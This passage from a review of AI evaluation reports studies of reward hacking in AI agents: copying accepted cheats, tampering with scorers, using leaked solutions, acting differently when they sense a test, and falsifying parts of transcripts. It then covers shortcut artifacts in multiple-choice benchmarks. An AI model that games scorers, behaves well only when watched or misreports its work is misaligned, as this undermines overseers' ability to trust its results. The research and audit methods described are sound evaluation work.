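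Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the word "accepted" influenced the agents. This resembles a reward model using length as a cue, but agents also cheated when they had nothing to copy. Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. These agents could evidently work out the cheat themselves, and a sentence about the scoring made many of them use it.

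Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the acceptance of a teammate's code as permission, or the code may show them a method that works. Both seem to contribute. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated, which is hard to explain by permission. But showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so a method alone was not enough for most of them.

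The effect was also partly temporary. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. A shortcut stored in the weights would not fade this way, although the tendency to respond to the record must be stored there.

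These experiments are weaker evidence about new exploits because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and writing code to fit a test is a well-known cheat that may have come up in the models' training. Cheating was also not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Differences between models

Other tests from 2026 also produced very different rates. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case,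 an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models are at the top of this table, among those that cheat least, so cheating doesn't follow directly from the ability to search for exploits. Differences in training probably explain much of this, which supports the view that developers can treat reward hacking as a training problem. However, the averages don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario out of 25.

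A low rate also depends on the test. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI used an automated monitor to look for prohibited actions and did not prompt any model to cheat. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models in those tests cheated and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them.

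Reward hacking differs most clearly from ordinary shortcut learning when an agent objects to an action and then takes it, because the agent has not confused the exploit with the task. A reward model that overrates length, by contrast, gives no sign of distinguishing length from quality. To audit the reward model, it makes sense to look for artifacts in the preference data and change the surface features of responses. To audit the agent, the auditor also has to look for weaknesses in the scoring system and vary what the agent is told about it.

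*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic terminal tasks and includes a check that detects their use. This makes it possible to test whether warning a model about some forms of cheating also prevents forms that the warning does not mention. A model that avoided only the listed exploits would not have learned the intention behind the warning.

Tests also need to vary whether the agent believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared prompts with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In one environment designed to tempt agents to cheat, adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative because it took a couple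 of days and covered one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task that was not designed as a trap.

If the result holds up, it suggests that a fix for reward hacking could create a new shortcut. If developers penalise cheating mainly in environments that look like tests, that appearance predicts when cheating will lower the reward. A model can then earn full reward by behaving well only when it seems to be in a test. Cheating would fall in recognisable tests but could continue at the same rate in ordinary use.

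## Artifacts in benchmarks and what a score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models and report progress. An artifact in a benchmark can make those scores misleading even if no developer has trained a model on the benchmark.

### Why a held-out test shares the artifacts

The designers of many benchmarks split one pool of items at random into a training set and a test set. Keeping the test items out of training stops a model from memorising their answers, but it doesn't remove artifacts, because the same writers, templates or programs produced both sets, as in the two-number example.

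In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the remaining text. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had no access to the X-rays, the text must have contained patterns that predicted the answers in both the training and test sets. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the base model came out a year before the benchmark.

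A shortcut can also work on a benchmark that the model has never trained on, because people who write test questions have similar habits. The right option may be the odd one out, or the wrong options may be false whatever the question is. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, received only the ten answer options for each question in MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. Guessing would score 10%. The model scored 23% without fine-tuning and 41% after fine-tuning on the options of other items. So 13 of the 31 points above guessing required no training on the benchmark's format, though some of the items may have been in the web text the model was originally trained on.

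### Scores with the question hidden

That experiment comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. This is a partial-input baseline for multiple-choice tests. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its test set and tested on the other half.

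| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

The 51% on MMMU Pro is remarkable because the model saw neither the image nor the question. The score may be somewhat too high, because MMMU Pro presents the same questions as text and as screenshots, and the researchers pooled the two. Unless they kept both copies of each question on the same side of the train-test split, the model could have memorised some answers.

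Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix earlier ones. TruthfulQA's wrong options were cut to one per question after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well. A model given only the options scores lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag without fine-tuning, but higher after fine-tuning. Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU's four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and the options-only score rose slightly even though the score for guessing fell by more than half.

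As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, these scores show what the options give away, not what a model uses when it can see the question.

### When success without the question is not a flaw

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that some of this success is legitimate. They tested 12 language models on three benchmarks, varying whether the models saw the question and whether they wrote out their reasoning. All 12 scored well above chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Reasoning improved accuracy in more than 24 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

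They then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning by strategy. Some models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A student with partial knowledge might use the same strategies in an exam.

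The written reasoning may not show how the models chose their answers, but it passed some basic checks. For example, it mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

Whether inferring the question is acceptable also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that reconstructs a science question and answers it has shown some knowledge of science, which may be all the benchmark is meant to test. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can read an X-ray, success without the X-ray counts against the benchmark, however clever the inference.

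Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks of visual understanding when they received no image. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes correct guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 60% with the image would score about 25% by guessing, which is 42% of its original accuracy. The size of the problem also varies widely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy across ten domains.

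### How common the flawed items are

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit benchmarks. Suppose a model sees only the answer options, which are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It could pick the can because that is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The audit counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models, without seeing the question, choose the right option but guess the question incorrectly.

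The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts once the researchers excluded items whose question the model had correctly inferred. The 6% could be too low, because 47% of the TruthfulQA items appear online and this method would count a remembered question as an inferred one. SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, had one of the higher shortcut rates, at a little over a fifth.

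The audit also checked whether items appear online or break any of 19 rules that teachers use to write exam questions. Ten language models then answered all the items. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Flaw | Items with the flaw | Items without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appears online | 78% | 76% |
| Has a shortcut | 73% | 77% |
| Breaks two or more writing rules | 75% | 84% |

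The models scored no higher on items with shortcuts than on the rest, which suggests that they gained little from the shortcuts when they could see the question. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, so it can't rule out some gain. Removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did.

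Badly written items distorted these scores more than any other flaw, mostly by lowering them. For example, one MMLU-Pro item is about the change in an element's atomic number, and the correct answer is "zero". A language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a model that understands the physics can choose it and lose the point.

*BenchMarker* estimates that 22% of MMLU-Pro items have an option marked wrong that is actually correct, up from 10% in MMLU. Language models do not reliably fix flawed items. When three models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA items, more than half of the new versions contained an error that the originals did not.

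### Filtering against one model does not protect against the next

An obvious way to repair a benchmark is to delete every item that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the law's wording, so someone who knows the law can spot the right option without reading the question.

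Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times from the options alone, with the options in random orders. Ovcharov deleted the items the model got right at least five times and a few with too many unreadable replies, leaving 8,128. Other models then answered the remaining items without seeing the questions.

Some models favour particular positions, and the right answer was at A in 29% of the remaining items. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's habit would score by itself:

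habit = Σ q_j g_j

Here q_j is how often the model picks position j, and g_j is how often the right answer is there.

| Model | Score without the question | Score from habit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

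The model used for filtering detected no remaining artifacts in the filtered set, but GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Llama scored above chance only because it answered A 92% of the time.

Shuffling the options doesn't solve the problem either. On 400 items, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, whichever positions it picks most often. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% with the answer at A to 65% with it at D, but its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was responding to both position and content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias, and its accuracies added up to 201%.

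The exam has been public since 2024, so the models might have remembered it. Ovcharov asked them to reproduce a missing wrong option word for word, which they could do only from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 8.6% of the items tested, but it was no better at answering those items without the question. It is more likely that the models recognised which options were plausible law. In another legal benchmark, LEXam, the options are pointers such as "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question, and models that saw only the options scored at chance.

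None of this shows that GPT-5.6 ignores the question when it has one. On the same 400 items, it scored 52.4% without the question (B) and 95.8% with it (F). Suppose that it got every item it could answer blind right again. It must then have answered at least this share of the other items correctly:

(F − B) / (1 − B) = (0.958 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 91%

The benchmark is leaky, but this model's score is still good evidence that it can use the question. A model that scored 55% with the question and 52% without it would have a lower bound of only 6%.

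### Accuracy and stability under reordering

Reordering the options is still a useful test of how much a model's answers depend on their position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a small model, Phi-3-mini, answering a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. The model chose A in all four orders, so it was right when "heat" was at A and wrong in the other three. A benchmark that used only the original order, which had "heat" at A, would give it full credit.

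*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) compares two measures of this sensitivity. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model doesn't always choose the same option as the options rotate through the positions. *RStd* measures how much accuracy depends on the right answer's position. It is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the accuracies with the right answer at A, B, C and D.

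The first four columns below show their results on MMLU when models answered directly. The last column gives the calculated flip rate for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. A model that guesses at random picks the same option in all four orders once in 64 tries on average.

| Model | Accuracy | RStd | Flip rate | Flip rate expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
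| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 0.4 | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 2.0 | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 2.3 | 31% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 5.6 | 55% | 54% |

The measured and expected flip rates are close for all four models. A high flip rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model relies on position, because an unsure model will also change its answers. RStd is a better sign that a model prefers certain positions.

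Hanna and Feng mainly found that accuracy, RStd and flip rate can change independently. When Llama reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose by 6 points and its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate hardly changed. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered without seeing the options and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell from 20% to 13% with no significant change in accuracy. When a program instead matched each model's free-form answer to the most similar option, the flip rate was zero by design, but accuracy on MMLU fell to between 37% and 47%.

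These results come from four small models on two benchmarks, and some of the flips may be due to random variation in the companies' servers. Larger models seem to have weaker position preferences. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used models to choose among candidate answers about videos, found that the bias is smaller in frontier models but still present. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias in almost every model it tested. That study compared accuracy across positions, as RStd does, so it doesn't establish that individual answers became stable.

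### Artifacts, leaks and faulty scorers

In an agent benchmark, a model works on a task in a computer environment, and a program or another model checks the result. The model can therefore pass in ways that have little to do with the wording of the items. This setup raises three problems, which need different fixes.

| Problem | What goes wrong | How to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact in the items | Some feature of the task predicts the answer | Partial-input baselines, conflict sets | Rewrite the items |
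| Leak of the answer | The model can obtain the answer itself, from its training data or the test environment | Searches for the items online, transcript review | Use new items, or remove access to the answer |
| Fault in the scorer | The scorer accepts work that doesn't do the task, or rejects work that does | Scoring the same work by another method, submitting worthless work | Change the scorer |

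The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly distinguishes "solution contamination" from "grader gaming", and found examples of both in the logs of its own tests.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks and faulty scorers before any model took the test. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for eight kinds of flaw, and then try to write a program that gets the highest score without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

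BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing and other computer work. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws were in the basic design, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same environment, or relying on test results that the agent could alter.

After one round of patches, the original exploits almost always failed, but when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues then repeated the auditing and patching on the four benchmarks with sounder designs. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left. For the benchmarks outside this group, they conclude that patches are not enough and the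 design has to change.

### Passes that agents did not earn

BenchJack shows what a benchmark permits, but not how models got their published scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined this by reviewing 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not really solve the task, and the share of passes that are unearned the *integrity gap*.

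An unearned pass counts as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent deliberately used an improper method that could affect its grade. In one unearned pass that was not a violation, the agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file, and the scorer did not detect the mistake. That is a fault in the scorer, so calling it cheating would be unfair.

Language models did most of the judging. One judge labelled each run, a second tried to overturn the label, and a different model settled disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated labels matched theirs on all 31. This is reassuring, but these were presumably the easier cases.

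The table shows violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. It includes only tasks that the model passed, and counts a task if any passing attempt involved a violation.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |

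In many of the violations, the model used the same leak, a copy of the reference solution still in the project's stored history. Successive models, except the newest, were increasingly likely to find and use it, so a leak that had little effect on one generation's scores could account for much of the next generation's.

Luo and colleagues don't credit the recent fall in violation rates to better alignment, because the test environments differed in what agents could reach. Differences in which tasks the newer models passed don't fully explain the fall either. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it seems to have completed, without a violation, most of the tasks that the older model had exploited. An unearned pass therefore doesn't show that the task was beyond the model's ability.

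They also repaired three tasks, and found that repeating the original exploit is not an adequate check of a repair. One patch blocked the recorded route to the protected material, but another copy remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy, none of the next attempts reached the material, and one passed legitimately. In another task, three models had passed by downloading a reference file instead of reconstructing a robot from its parts. After the researchers blocked the network, each model got three new attempts, and only Fable 5 passed, once. The task was still solvable, but the earlier passes were almost no evidence of which models could solve it.

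Agents may also target the scorer itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, concludes that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, so even a careful review can miss something.

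### How to judge a reported score

Start with the claim that somebody wants to support with the score. "This model knows Ukrainian law" and "this model can apply the law to a case" need different evidence, even if both rest on the same exam. Then ask for the following:

1. **Baselines.** Ask what the most common answer and the best fixed position score, and what the same model scores without the question, image or other essential input. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, because Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. If the model does nearly as well without the input, its score is not evidence that it can use that input. If it does much better with the input, the formula (F − B)/(1 − B) gives a lower bound for the items it could not answer blind. If only a specially trained baseline does well, the benchmark has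 an artifact that this model may not use.

2. **A conflict set.** This settles whether the model uses the artifact. If accuracy holds up on the conflict items, the original score can stand as far as that artifact is concerned. If the model switches to the shortcut's answers, accuracy on the conflict set is the better guide to its ability. If it also fails on the controls, the score applies only to inputs very like those in the benchmark.

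3. **Several option orders.** Ask for the average accuracy over all rotations, the flip rate and RStd. If the average is lower than the published score, use the average. A high RStd points to a position preference, while a high flip rate with a low RStd looks more like uncertainty. If reordering changes the scores by more than the gap between two models, the benchmark doesn't show which is better.

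4. **Transcript review.** For agents, ask who reviewed the passing runs, how many they read and what they counted as cheating. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent cheating, and suggests using AI tools to read more of the logs. If 2% of the runs involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding none. The logs should also come from a system that the agent cannot alter. Without any review, a high score shows that the agent satisfied the scorer, which is a weaker claim than that it did the work.

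5. **Rescoring.** For multiple-choice questions, the model can answer freely while a second model compares its answer with the correct one. On a set of hard maths problems, Chandak and colleagues found that this agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the model could not solve unaided. The method needs questions with one clear answer, so some items will need rewriting. If the ranking of the models changes, the original ranking partly reflected skill at choosing among options.

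To rescore an agent, evaluators remove its unearned passes, repair those tasks and run them again. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that 20 of those passes were unearned. The integrity gap is 20/70, or 29%, and the evidence supports 50 solved tasks. If the agent earns passes on 12 of the 20 repaired tasks, its score becomes 62. Any other model in the comparison also needs to be run on the repaired tasks.
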